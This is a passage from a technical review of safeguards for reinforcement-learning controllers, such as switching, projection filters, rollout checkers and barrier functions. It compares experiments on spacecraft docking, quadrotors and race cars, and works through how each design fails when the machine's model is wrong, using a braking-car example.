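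The experiment also does not show that a safeguard generally improves the final policy. On the quadrotor, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC failed without a safeguard, with rewards between −0.86 and −0.90, but discrete PPO succeeded without one. It scored −0.11 with no violations in the final test, which equals the best result of any PPO learner with a safeguard.

### Switching and filtering in 880 trained agents

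Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out how the type of safeguard affects learning. Their safeguards either switch to a backup controller or filter the action through a quadratic program. Both kinds can use an explicit safe set, given by formulas, or an implicit one, found by simulating the backup controller.

The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and has to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit falls as it approaches, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

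Hamilton and colleagues trained agents with PPO and SAC under five conditions. Two had no safeguard, and one of these penalized violations. The other three had a safeguard and recorded the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, or the executed action. They tested all four safeguards on the docking tasks and implicit switching on the pendulum. They used ten random seeds for each of the 88 combinations, for a total of 880 agents.

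After training, each agent ran 100 test episodes with the safeguard on and 100 with it off. The table shows the docking results for PPO agents that were penalized for interventions. Violations are averages per episode with the safeguard off.

| Task and safeguard in training | Success, safeguard on | Success, safeguard off | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit switching | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
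| 2D, implicit switching | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D, explicit filtering | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 2D, implicit filtering | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| 3D, explicit switching | 94% | 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, implicit switching | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
| 3D, explicit filtering | 89% | 89% | 6.0 |
| 3D, implicit filtering | 3% | 0% | 78 |

Explicit switching was the only safeguard that produced good agents on both tasks with few violations after its removal, so Hamilton and colleagues judged it the most effective for training. They suggest that switching lets the agent explore freely until the last moment, whereas filtering steers it away from the border earlier, which gives it less varied data.

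Chance had a large influence on success rates. Hamilton and colleagues report four groups of agents that trained without a safeguard but with a penalty for violations, one group for each safeguard comparison. These groups should have had the same training, but their success rates in two dimensions ranged from 68% to 93%, which gives a rough idea of the effect of chance. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two safeguards is therefore weak evidence. The violation counts are more informative, because all four groups averaged about one violation per episode, compared with about 150 for three of the safeguards in two dimensions.

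The failure of implicit filtering in three dimensions probably has little to do with learning. The filter intervened at almost every step, whatever the agent did. Agents that had never trained with it docked in 80% of episodes with the filter off and 3% with it on.

Hamilton and colleagues ranked the safeguards by how well agents performed without them, but an engineer who plans to keep the safeguard on might choose a different one. In two dimensions with the safeguard on, the filtered agents docked slightly more often than the agents with explicit switching, and they needed about 500 steps instead of 710. In three dimensions, explicit filtering had no such advantage.

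### On-policy and off-policy learners

Hamilton and colleagues also concluded that PPO benefits more from a safeguard than SAC does. The docking tasks are a poor test of this because SAC hardly learned them. In the two-dimensional task, every SAC group docked in fewer than 6% of episodes, whether or not it trained with a safeguard. The tasks' designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO learned less well than DQN. The policies choose both a command and how long to hold it before measuring the state again. If the machine is predicted to leave its safe range, a standard linear controller takes over and the learner loses 100 points. On a pendulum, DQN learned to hold each command for 0.397 s on average, close to the 0.4 s maximum. PPO either chose the shortest time or kept triggering the safeguard, and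 its best average was about 0.09 s.

Haroon and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of the large penalties. An off-policy learner can store each one and learn from it many times, while PPO soon discards it. The size of the penalty may matter too. Hamilton and colleagues subtracted only 1 point per intervention on the pendulum, where a good step earned about 5.

Haroon and colleagues also trained DQN with neither the safeguard nor its penalty, using three random seeds for each task. The average holding time fell from 0.385 to 0.266 s on the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 s on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 s on a planar quadrotor. The combination therefore helped, but because both parts were removed together, we can't tell whether the override or the penalty was responsible. For a quadrotor in three dimensions trained with SAC, however, the holding time was about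 0.3 s either way, although the quadrotor tilted roughly twice as much when it had trained without the safeguard.

### Dependence on the safeguard

An agent depends on its safeguard if it can't behave safely and successfully without it. In Hamilton and colleagues' tests, PPO agents trained in two dimensions without a penalty showed this most clearly. With implicit filtering, they docked in 96% of episodes while the filter was on and in 19% after it was removed. With implicit switching, success fell from 92% to 34%.

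Under action aliasing, an agent has no reason to learn the safe action itself unless a penalty gives it one. With explicit switching in two dimensions, a penalty reduced violations from 155 to 1.2 per episode after the safeguard was removed. The penalty did not always work, as the other three safeguards show, and whether an agent came to depend on the safeguard varied with the random seed. Even the best group averaged about one violation per episode, so a low intervention rate in training does not justify removing the safeguard.

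The unpenalized agents with explicit switching had an average return of −22.5 in two dimensions, even with the safeguard on. The scoring subtracts at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit, and none of its other terms could produce such a low return. So the safeguard evidently did not hold these agents to the limit, perhaps because the backup controller took time to slow the spacecraft down.

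Oh and colleagues prove that a learner can depend on a safety filter without losing performance, as long as the filter stays on. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so it earns the same return with or without the filter. No other policy can earn more under the filter, because the filter executes only safe actions. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best safe return without it. An algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one.

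The proof does not depend on which safe action the filter substitutes. Full braking and projection lead to the same best return, so they can differ only in how fast and how reliably the learner reaches it. The theorem does not cover the speed of learning. It requires the filter to allow every safe action. A checker that rejects some safe actions can lower the best achievable return.

Oh and colleagues compared returns as well as violations. On a goal-reaching task, the wheeled robot that trained with a rollout checker matched the return of an unprotected learner. On a second task, driving quickly around a circle inside four walls, the protected learner improved faster and reached a clearly higher return. Faster driving earned more reward but also caused more crashes, and each crash ended the unprotected learner's episode. On the goal-reaching task, the robot could often take the shortest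 path without meeting an obstacle, so the checker had fewer harmful actions to prevent.

Oh and colleagues cite Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig's *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025) as earlier evidence that a filter can speed up learning. They also cite it, among other works, for a problem that arises when a policy doesn't account for its filter. The policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, and the machine chatters between those actions and the filter's corrections.

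### Sampling until an action passes

A learner can also use rejections without executing a fallback. Hung and colleagues let a stochastic policy propose actions until the checker accepts one. The executed action then follows the distribution

π†(a | s) = π(a | s)/Z(s) for every allowed action a,

where Z(s) is the probability that a single proposal passes. Allowed actions keep their relative probabilities, so the executed action still reflects what the policy prefers. A random draw from the safe set ignores those preferences, and projection concentrates them on the border. The method also works when the allowed actions form separate ranges, as they do for the car facing a post.

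The policy needs an average of 1/Z(s) proposals to find an allowed action, where Z(s) is the probability that a single proposal is allowed. If the car's policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it needs about six proposals. At a mean of +1, it needs about 38. An untrained policy could need far more, and it would rarely try most of the allowed actions.

Hung and colleagues therefore train the policy to propose allowed actions more often. For each rejected proposal, they add a record in which the machine stays in the same state, earns no reward and receives a constant penalty K. The machine never executes the rejected action, so the record describes an imaginary step. If V is the value of the current state, w the weight of the penalty and γ the discount factor, the rejected proposal has the value

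−wK + γV.

With positive rewards, the discount alone makes a rejection slightly worse than an equally good allowed action, and the penalty widens the gap. Hung and colleagues show that the best policies are the same with and without the imaginary steps. They also train one version of SAC for all weights at once, so they don't have to tune w.

In tests on simulated walking and running robots, communication networks and bicycle sharing, the method learned faster than earlier methods for constrained actions, both per step and in computing time. It also took the least time to choose an action. It still solved some quadratic programs, but in most cases 100 to 100,000 times fewer than the other methods.

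The constraints in these tests, such as a limit on total power, apply directly to the action, and a computer can check them almost instantly. A checker that has to simulate a braking manoeuvre takes longer. At 2 ms per check, 38 attempts would take 76 ms, most of the time available to a robot that acts every 100 ms. The robot would still need a stored fallback for steps when no proposal passes in time.

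## How does each fail when the model is wrong?

All of these safeguards need a model to decide what is safe. Model mismatch is any difference between that model and the real machine. For example, brakes wear out, tyres lose grip on a wet road, a robot arm picks up a load that isn't in the equations, or commands reach the motors later than the designer assumed.

A safety layer and a checker built on the same wrong model certify the same wrong set of actions. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) place a checker between learned components and the robot, and prove that the robot executes only actions the checker allows. They note that this shows which constraints the system enforces, not whether the robot is physically safe. Their guarantee does not cover payloads missing from the model or obstacles in a sensor's blind spot. The safety theorem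 for Black-Box Simplex likewise assumes a correct decision module, and Mehmood and colleagues note that reachability checks need an accurate model.

### A car with weak brakes

In the earlier example, the car is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, and the model assumes the car can brake at up to 2 m/s². If worn brakes manage only 1.7 m/s² but still deliver any gentler command exactly, stopping from speed v takes v²/3.4 metres instead of v²/4. The earlier calculation then gives a highest safe acceleration of −1.43 m/s² instead of −0.94 m/s². Both safeguards therefore approve accelerations between −1.43 and −0.94 m/s², all of which lead to a crash.

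If the policy proposes +1, the layer projects it to −0.94. Half a second later the car is 3.12 m from the wall at 3.53 m/s. It needs 3.67 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

The checker rejects +1 and the fallback brakes fully. The car stops after 4.71 m, 0.29 m before the wall.

The checker did not detect the weak brakes. If the policy had proposed −0.94, the checker would have accepted it and the car would have crashed, as it did with the layer. The fallback saved the car because in the model it stops 1 m short of the wall, which left a 1 m margin for the weaker braking. The table compares three responses to the proposal, each lasting half a second and followed by full braking. The delay is the time the car coasts before the first command takes effect.

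| First action | Distance to spare in the model | Weakest brakes that still stop the car | Longest delay it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking, −2 m/s² | 1.00 m | 1.60 m/s² | 0.25 s |
| Middle of the supposed safe range, −1.47 m/s² | 0.52 m | 1.67 m/s² | 0.13 s |
| Projection, −0.94 m/s² | 0 m | 2.00 m/s² | 0 s |

The car stays safe as long as the error in its distance sensor is no larger than the distance it has to spare. Projection onto the border of the safe set leaves no distance to spare, so any kind of error in the dangerous direction causes a violation.

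This weakness comes from choosing an action on the border of the safe set, so a checker can have it too. A checker that falls back on the nearest accepted sample would also brake at −1 m/s² and crash. A layer can instead aim for a point some way inside the safe set, which Krasowski and colleagues suggest as a direction for research on projection.

If the model is too pessimistic, the layer does better. For example, if the real brakes are stronger than 2 m/s², both safeguards intervene when they don't need to, but the layer slows the car less than the fallback does.

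### The argument for replacement under uncertainty

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) gave a theoretical reason to prefer replacement. The method uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute V(x), the smallest future safety margin, but adds a disturbance d that stands for everything the model leaves out. The calculation assumes d acts as badly as it can within a bound D(x).

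While V is positive, the learner does as it likes. When V reaches zero, the safeguard executes

the action u that maximizes the minimum, over all d in D(x), of the rate of change of V.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, it would be enough to project the learner's action onto the nearest one that keeps V from becoming negative. They instead choose the action with the largest predicted gain in V, because the prediction may be wrong.

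A theorem in the same paper explains why a high V helps. If the disturbance bound is correct at every state where V equals some number α between zero and its present value, the best safe action keeps V at α or above, even if the bound is wrong everywhere else. A machine deep inside the safe set has many values of α that might meet this condition, while a machine on the border has only α = 0.

Suppose the car's brakes work as modelled except on a patch of oil covering the last half metre before the wall. V is the spare distance d − v²/4, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed, and it starts at 1 m. If the car brakes fully when V = 0.6, it stops 0.6 m from the wall, before it reaches the oil. Projection reduces V to zero, so the car needs the whole distance to the wall to stop. It slides on the oil and crashes.

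The theorem does not cover worn brakes, which are weak everywhere. In that case the car stayed safe because it had a metre to spare and the weak brakes used up only 0.71 m of it.

### When the program has no solution

Projection onto the border also leaves full braking as the only allowed action at the next step. The program's upper and lower limits then coincide, so a tiny rounding error can push the lower limit above the upper one and leave the program with no solution.

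When Krasowski and colleagues used projection, small numerical errors made the projection infeasible, and they had to reuse earlier solutions or switch to a failsafe controller. Partly for this reason, they advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build on.

With worn brakes the gap is much larger than a rounding error. After the projected step, the car brakes as hard as it can, and half a second later it is 1.56 m from the wall at 2.68 m/s. The layer's two limits are now

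a ≤ −2.45

a ≥ −2.

No action meets both constraints. What the car does next depends on the software, which might raise an error, return its last attempted solution or hold the previous command. Training on this state also fails, because the layer has no solution to differentiate. A checker in the same state would reject every proposal but still have a braking command to execute, although braking can no longer prevent the crash.

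Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that barrier-function filters can have no solution for other reasons too, including actuator limits, conflicting constraints and added robustness margins. These filters check only one step ahead, so an action that satisfies the condition now can lead to a state where no action does.

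A common repair is a slack variable, which lets the action exceed the safety limit for a penalty. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, use one in a filter for simulated race cars. Their program minimizes the squared correction plus ρ times the squared slack. The slack relaxes only the safety constraints, not the actuator limits. Such a program always has a solution, because the slack can absorb any shortfall. Theirs had one at all 74,590 control steps for which they recorded the solver's behaviour.

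When no action satisfies every constraint, the slack lets the program return one anyway and measures the violation, whose size depends on the weight ρ. For the car with limits of −2.45 and −2 and a proposed acceleration of +1, a weight of 1 produces an acceleration of −0.73, because the program then penalizes a correction as heavily as a violation of the same size. The car brakes fully only when the weight reaches about 7.

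### Gradients from a misplaced boundary

The derivative of a projection is exact for the set the engineer supplied. If that set is wrong, the derivative can send the learner in the wrong direction.

In the example of two motors that share a power supply, the model's limit is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. If the second motor actually draws twice as much power as the first, the true limit is a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 1. The policy outputs (1.0, 0.6) and the layer returns (0.7, 0.3), which overloads the supply by 0.3. If the critic's gradient there is (1, 1.5), extra power looks more valuable for the second motor than for the first.

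| Boundary used | Gradient that reaches the proposal |
|---|---|
| a₁ + a₂ = 1 (model) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| a₁ + 2a₂ = 1 (real) | (0.20, −0.10) |

The layer shifts power toward the second motor and makes the overload worse. With the true boundary, the gradient would shift power toward the first motor, whose power is cheaper. Training on the real machine might reveal the problem if the overload lowers the reward, but training in a simulator with the same error as the model will not.

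A black-box checker gives the policy no gradient, but if training penalizes the policy for interventions, the same model errors still affect what it learns. In the worn-brakes example, the checker does not intervene on a proposal of −1.2, so the policy receives no penalty even though the action leads to a crash.

A filter's constraints also contain derivatives. In Vamsi and colleagues' filter, each safety constraint includes the slope of the barrier function multiplied by the derivative of the car's motion with respect to the command. A model that predicts positions well can therefore still make the constraints wrong if its derivatives are poor. For a simplified version of the filter with one constraint, they bound the resulting error in the command. One term of the bound grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ measures how strongly the command can influence the barrier, so halving σ makes that term 16 times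 as large.

Vamsi and colleagues saw the effect at 6 m/s, where the front tyres reach the limit of their grip. The derivative with respect to steering changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall. They think only a filter that plans further ahead would remove this failure.

### Race cars with the wrong model

The same study shows how much harm a filter with the wrong model can do. The simulated car drove along a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide, with tyres that could lose grip and actuators that responded with a lag. A sampling-based planner chose the commands. One filter applied to these commands used a barrier function for a kinematic model, which describes only the geometry of the car's motion and ignores grip. The other used a model and barrier functions learned from data on the simulated car. Each combination drove 200 layouts at each speed. A run counted as unsafe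 if the car collided or left the track.

| Filter on the planner | Unsafe runs at 3.5 m/s | Unsafe runs at 4 m/s | Successful runs at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 168 |
| Kinematic model | 58 | 70 | 55 |
| Learned model | 0 | 0 | 169 |

At 4 m/s, the planner had almost six times as many unsafe runs with the kinematic-model filter as with no filter, which shows that a safeguard can make a machine more dangerous. The two filters differ in more than their models, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to model mismatch alone.

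Vamsi and colleagues then reduced the friction in the simulator without changing the learned models, which assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. They used 16 layouts at 4 m/s.

| Real friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, learned filter | Goal reached, planner alone | Goal reached, learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter still helped, although 16 runs are too few to say by how much. It used its slack on about 1% of steps, compared with 0.16% at the original friction. One constraint in the filter caps the sideways acceleration at 80% of the assumed grip, which is within the available grip at a friction of 0.85 but not at 0.70. Margins like this may explain much of the filter's tolerance of errors in the assumed friction. When Vamsi and colleagues removed the cap in a separate test at the original friction, the car left the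 learned safe set and the filter used its slack on 2.77% of steps.

### How a checker's protection runs out

The fallback's spare metre protects the car only while the fallback is in control, because the policy can use up that margin once it regains control. Suppose the car with worn brakes has a policy that always proposes coasting. The checker rejects the first four proposals, and the fallback slows the car to 0.6 m/s, 0.4 m from the wall. The checker then accepts the fifth proposal because the model predicts that the car will end the step 10 cm from the wall and need 9 cm to stop. The real car needs 10.6 cm and touches the wall at about 0.14 m/s.

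A stored fallback can also fail by itself. Suppose it consists of four half-second commands of −2 followed by a command of 0. In the model, the car is stationary after two seconds, so repeating the last command forever is safe. The real car is still rolling at 0.6 m/s when its brakes release 0.4 m from the wall, and it hits the wall. The proof for Black-Box Simplex relies on the remaining commands being safe from the state the machine has actually reached, but here the checker simulated a different state. A fallback that keeps measuring the speed and brakes until the car stops would leave it 0.29 m from the wall.

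But feedback cannot compensate for too little braking power. If the brakes can slow the car at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 5.33 m to stop and hits the wall at 1 m/s even if the fallback takes over immediately.

Designers can guard against such errors by making the checker more cautious, but then it may reject so much that the learned policy hardly acts. Jäger and colleagues describe this problem in reachability analysis. Simple shapes cannot exactly match the curved sets that nonlinear motion produces, so the program encloses each set in a slightly larger one. The excess accumulates with each step, so the checker triggers the fallback long before the machine is in danger.

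*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports an extreme case in which the shield intervened at every step of a simulated task. The backup controller came from a linear approximation of the robot's motion. The robot stayed perfectly safe, but the learned policy never controlled it. The paper attributes such results to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the verified safe set. Zhong and colleagues want researchers to report how often a fallback takes over as well as the number of collisions, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is of little use.

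### Bounds on the error

The most direct defence is to assume a range of possible behaviour and require safety across the whole range. For the car, the engineer could assume weaker brakes than the manufacturer promises.

| Assumed braking | Highest safe speed at 5 m | Highest allowed acceleration at 5 m and 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | 4.47 m/s | −0.94 m/s² |
| 1.7 m/s² | 4.12 m/s | −1.43 m/s² |
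| 1.6 m/s² | 4.00 m/s | −1.60 m/s² |
| 1.5 m/s² | 3.87 m/s | None |

If the assumed braking is 1.7 m/s² or less, the layer and the checker both protect the car with worn brakes, provided the car starts inside the smaller safe set. But assuming 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 lowers the highest speed at 5 m by 13%, even if the brakes are new. Fisac and colleagues describe the same trade-off for learning, since a wide bound leaves a small safe set in which to explore.

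Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predictions cover everything safety-relevant that the real machine can do. The model can be much simpler than the machine as long as its error term is wide enough. In conformance testing, engineers record the machine's behaviour and widen the error term until the model's predictions cover every recording.

Recordings only cover what happened during the tests. If an engineer runs n braking tests under the same conditions and takes the weakest result as the worst case, the next test has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being weaker, or 1% after 99 tests. If all the tests took place on a dry road, they can't be used to estimate this chance on a wet one.

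Delays need similar treatment. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) applies the safety condition to the machine's predicted state when the command takes effect, and adds a term to cover prediction errors. If the brakes respond 0.1 s late, the car will be 4.6 m from the wall by then, and the highest safe acceleration is about −1.34 instead of −0.94. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) points out that a filter testing its constraints only at fixed instants can also miss a violation between them.

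### Robust barrier functions

A barrier function can include a margin for error. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the condition

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(current state),

where c ≥ 0 is the margin and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast h may fall. If the real next value of h falls short of the prediction by no more than c, the real machine satisfies the original condition without the margin. The paper's title refers to e-values, a statistical measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks it, which suits a margin that has to hold while data keep arriving.

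The margin c has to cover the model's error over the whole stop, because the error recurs at every step. For the car, let h = d − v²/4 and γ = 1. During the first half second of full braking, the worn brakes leave h about 0.27 m below the prediction. If c is set to 0.27 m, the layer changes the proposal of +1 to −1.21. At the next step the car has to brake fully, and the weak brakes use up most of the margin. One step later the program has no solution, and the car crashes. At this speed the car needs a margin of about 0.48 m after the first step, and the required margin grows with the square of the speed.

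*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a convex control invariant set instead of a hand-picked function. Its barrier measures how far the set would have to shrink or grow for its border to pass through the current state. One parameter determines how early the filter intervenes, so the machine need not run up to the border. If disturbances stay within a known bound, the filter guarantees that the machine meets its constraints and returns toward the invariant set after a disturbance pushes it out.

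### Learning the error from data

A learned disturbance bound can be narrower where the model is good than a fixed bound, which has to cover the worst case everywhere. Fisac and colleagues estimate the disturbance by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the measured one. They fit a Gaussian process to these differences, which gives a mean and standard deviation for every state. Their bound D(x) is the 95% interval around the mean.

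In one experiment, a real quadrotor had to follow a path near the ground. It started with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. After 10 seconds of flight, a computer took about 2 seconds to calculate a new bound and safe set. The new set was too large because the estimate was overconfident with so little data. With 20 seconds of data, the computer produced a set between the first two in size, and the quadrotor could follow its path again.

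Krasowski and colleagues note that a Gaussian process cannot support a hard guarantee, since the real disturbance may lie outside any interval it gives. Vamsi and colleagues add a margin, chosen on test data, to their learned barrier. Without a margin, the obstacle barrier classified 1.70% of unsafe test states as safe. A margin of 0.1 cut this to 0.076% and a margin of 0.2 cut it to zero, so they used 0.2. Unsafe states outside the test sample could still be misclassified as safe.

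*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a method that infers hidden properties of the machine while it runs. The method then blocks actions that might be unsafe, using conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into an interval for the next one. In simulations with dynamics outside the training range, the shielded learners committed fewer violations than the methods they were compared with. The theory bounds the average rate of violations but does not rule them out.

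### Watching the predictions

A safeguard can also compare its predictions with what happens and become more cautious when the two differ. Fisac and colleagues calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if V is still positive.

In the test, a light quadrotor tracked a slow up-and-down path with a bound of ±2 m/s², more than enough for normal flight. After about 45 seconds, a fan was switched on to disturb the air near the floor. Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the safeguard was still running. With the monitor, it detected the discrepancy, climbed away and avoided the disturbed region for the rest of the flight. In the earlier experiment, the monitor had also detected the overconfident safe set and kept the quadrotor from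 descending until better data arrived.

Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar idea by Fulton and Platzer, who use one monitor to limit the actions and another to test whether recent motion agrees with the model. A later version keeps several candidate models, and its guarantee holds only if at least one of them is always correct.

Monitoring works only if the error shows up in time. The car's worn brakes behave normally up to 1.7 m/s², so the layer's projected command of −0.94 m/s² produces exactly the predicted motion. The fault first shows at the next step, when the crash is already unavoidable. The checker's fallback, full braking, exposes the fault at once. After half a second the car is moving at 3.15 m/s instead of the predicted 3.00, and it can still stop. If the checker then corrects its model, it will also reject the coasting proposal that would have brought the car into the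 wall. A brief hard-braking test before the journey would give a layer the same information.

### No matched comparison

No published experiment appears to have given a projection layer and a black-box checker the same wrong model and counted the violations of each. Krasowski and colleagues used one safe set for all their methods, but the disturbances stayed within the bound the set allowed for, so no method was tested with a wrong model. Hamilton and colleagues compared switching with optimization-based filters, but they studied the effects on training rather than tolerance of modelling errors.

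Each of the tests that do include model mismatch covers only one design. Vamsi and colleagues varied friction but tested only optimization-based filters, and the quadrotor near the fan had only a replacement safeguard. Jäger and colleagues report that their Simplex design kept a path-following robot safe under injected faults. They also tested it in a simulator that included effects missing from the model, and on a physical robot.

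The case for replacement when the model is wrong therefore rests on Fisac and colleagues' argument and on calculations like the one for the car. A fair experiment must give both designs the same margin. A layer that always kept a half-metre margin would also have stopped the car with worn brakes, while slowing it less in the first half second than full braking did.

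## Can the two be combined?

A safety layer changes the policy's proposed command as little as possible, and a checker with a stored fallback still provides a command to execute when the layer fails. An engineer can combine the two approaches by running both in sequence, training the policy on a smooth approximation of the checker, or replacing the abrupt switch to the fallback with a gradual one.

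### A layer, a checker and a fallback in sequence

At each time step, the combined safeguard works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The layer corrects it.
3. The checker simulates the corrected action followed by a fallback plan.
4. If the simulation is safe, the machine executes the corrected action and stores the new plan. If it isn't, or time runs out, the machine executes the next command of the plan already in storage.

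The safety guarantee depends on the checker and the stored plan. The checker tests a corrected action like any other proposal, so the induction proof for Black-Box Simplex applies unchanged. The layer can therefore use a rough model, or a solver that sometimes leaves small violations, without making the machine unsafe, though the layer's errors will make the machine fall back to the stored plan more often.

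The checker protects only against errors that it doesn't share with the layer. If neither accounts for the car's worn brakes, the layer outputs −0.94 m/s², the checker accepts it, and the car crashes. If only the checker assumes the weaker braking of 1.7 m/s², its limit at 5 m and 4 m/s is −1.43 m/s². It therefore rejects the layer's −0.94 and the car brakes fully, as it would without a layer. The layer is useful only if its margin is at least as large as the checker's. It would then brake at −1.43, which the checker would accept.

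### The Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, by Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, combines these parts in a Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer (BRSL) for robots whose equations of motion are unknown.

BRSL uses 500 time steps recorded before training, while each robot followed random commands in an empty space. For each step of a plan, it fits a linear model to the recordings around the expected state and action. It then enlarges the predicted set of states to cover noise, fitting error, and the robot's possible behavior between recorded points. The allowance for behavior between points grows with the gaps in the data and with a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly the robot's response can change.

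A linear program then compares each predicted set with each obstacle and returns a number v. In one dimension, if the robot's possible positions have centre c₁ and half-width r₁, and the obstacle has centre c₂ and half-width r₂, then

v = |c₁ − c₂|/(r₁ + r₂),

and the two overlap when v ≤ 1. Suppose the robot could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 m along a corridor and an obstacle covers 2.1 to 2.9 m. Then v = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, so a collision is possible. The derivative of v shows that moving the robot's centre back increases v by about 1.67 per metre, so 15 cm is enough.

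BRSL uses this derivative to adjust the planned actions in small steps. It then checks the whole repaired plan again and requires it to end with the robot stopped. If BRSL finds no such plan in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan. BRSL uses the derivative only to repair plans at run time. The policy learns from the executed actions and from a penalty for unsafe plans.

Selim and colleagues prove that the robot never collides if the noise stays within its bounds, the Lipschitz constant and the allowance for gaps are large enough, the robot can brake to a stop, and it senses every stationary obstacle perfectly. The proof doesn't require the gradient steps to succeed, and it doesn't depend on the neural networks that predict the robot's surroundings. However, the evidence that a particular robot satisfies the assumptions is empirical. Selim and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz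 constant from the recordings and judged 500 steps sufficient because the tests went well.

The experiments compared BRSL with a learner without a safeguard, Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, the plan-sampling method RTS, and SAILR, which switches to a backup policy when the learner's proposed action looks riskier than the backup's.

| Method | Wheeled robot: reached goal | Wheeled robot: collided | Quadrotor: reached goal | Quadrotor: collided | Hexarotor in wind: collided |
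|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRSL | 57% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| RTS | 52% | 0% | 66% | 0% | 2% |
| Dalal and colleagues' layer | 53% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 7% |
| SAILR | 48% | 7.3% | 61% | 9.2% | 14% |
| No safeguard | 42% | 48% | 54% | 59% | 63% |

Only BRSL had no collisions on any of the three robots. With BRSL, the wheeled robot still missed the goal in 43% of episodes, which must have run out of time. In a fourth task, where the highest rewards lay next to the forbidden region, BRSL earned 118 points and the layer from Dalal and colleagues earned 78, both without collisions.

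On the hexarotor, BRSL took 72 ms per step on average, with a standard deviation of 35 ms, while RTS took 291 ms. The robot acts every 100 ms, so BRSL needs its rule for missed deadlines. The experiments don't include a version of BRSL without the gradient repair, so they don't show how much the repair adds to the checker and the fallback.

### Ranking plans before the check

Zhong and colleagues combine a fixed checker with a learned model that ranks plans instead of correcting them. The model scores up to 16 candidates by expected progress and risk, the checker removes the forbidden ones, and the robot starts on the best of the rest. If none remain, the robot works down a ladder of fallbacks:

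1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance.
2. Reverse to the last state in which some candidate passed.
3. Search again with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a human operator to take over.

Unlike a stored braking command, the lower rungs let the robot resume its task. Each version ran for 600 episodes in simulated manipulation tasks.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Used the fallback |
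|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| Checker only | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 0% |
| Both | 62% | 3% | 8% |

Using the checker and the ranking together raised success by 7 points over the checker alone, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.014). The gain over the ranking alone was only 3 points, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.29), but adding the checker cut the number of episodes with a collision from about 54 to 18.

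The robot is guaranteed to execute only permitted plans, however bad the ranking is, although 3% of episodes still had a collision. Separating the check from the ranking also helps with timing. On the robot's own computer, the check took 14 ms and the full ranked decision took 590 ms, so the robot uses the latest ranking available and never waits for a new one.

### Training on an approximation of the checker

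A yes-or-no checker has no useful slope, but an engineer can train a network to imitate it:

1. Run the checker on many states and actions and record its answers.
2. Train a network to predict the probability g(x, a) that action a passes in state x.
3. Add −log g(x, p) to the policy's loss, so that the network's gradient pushes proposals toward actions that pass.
4. Keep the exact checker and its fallback in force, during training and afterwards.

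For the car at 5 m and 4 m/s, suppose the network has learned

g(a) = 1/(1 + e^{5(a + 0.94)}).

At a proposal of +1, −log g rises by about 5 for each extra m/s², which gives the policy a clear gradient toward braking. Without the logarithm, the gradient would be much smaller, because g itself changes by only 0.0003 per m/s² at that point.

An error in the network affects learning and safety differently. Take a policy that wants to brake as gently as the network allows.

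| Limit according to the network | What the policy learns | Result with the exact checker | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.74 m/s² (too lenient) | To propose −0.74 | Rejection, then full braking | Crash at about 0.9 m/s |
| −1.20 m/s² (too strict) | To propose −1.20 | Safe, but brakes harder than necessary | The same |

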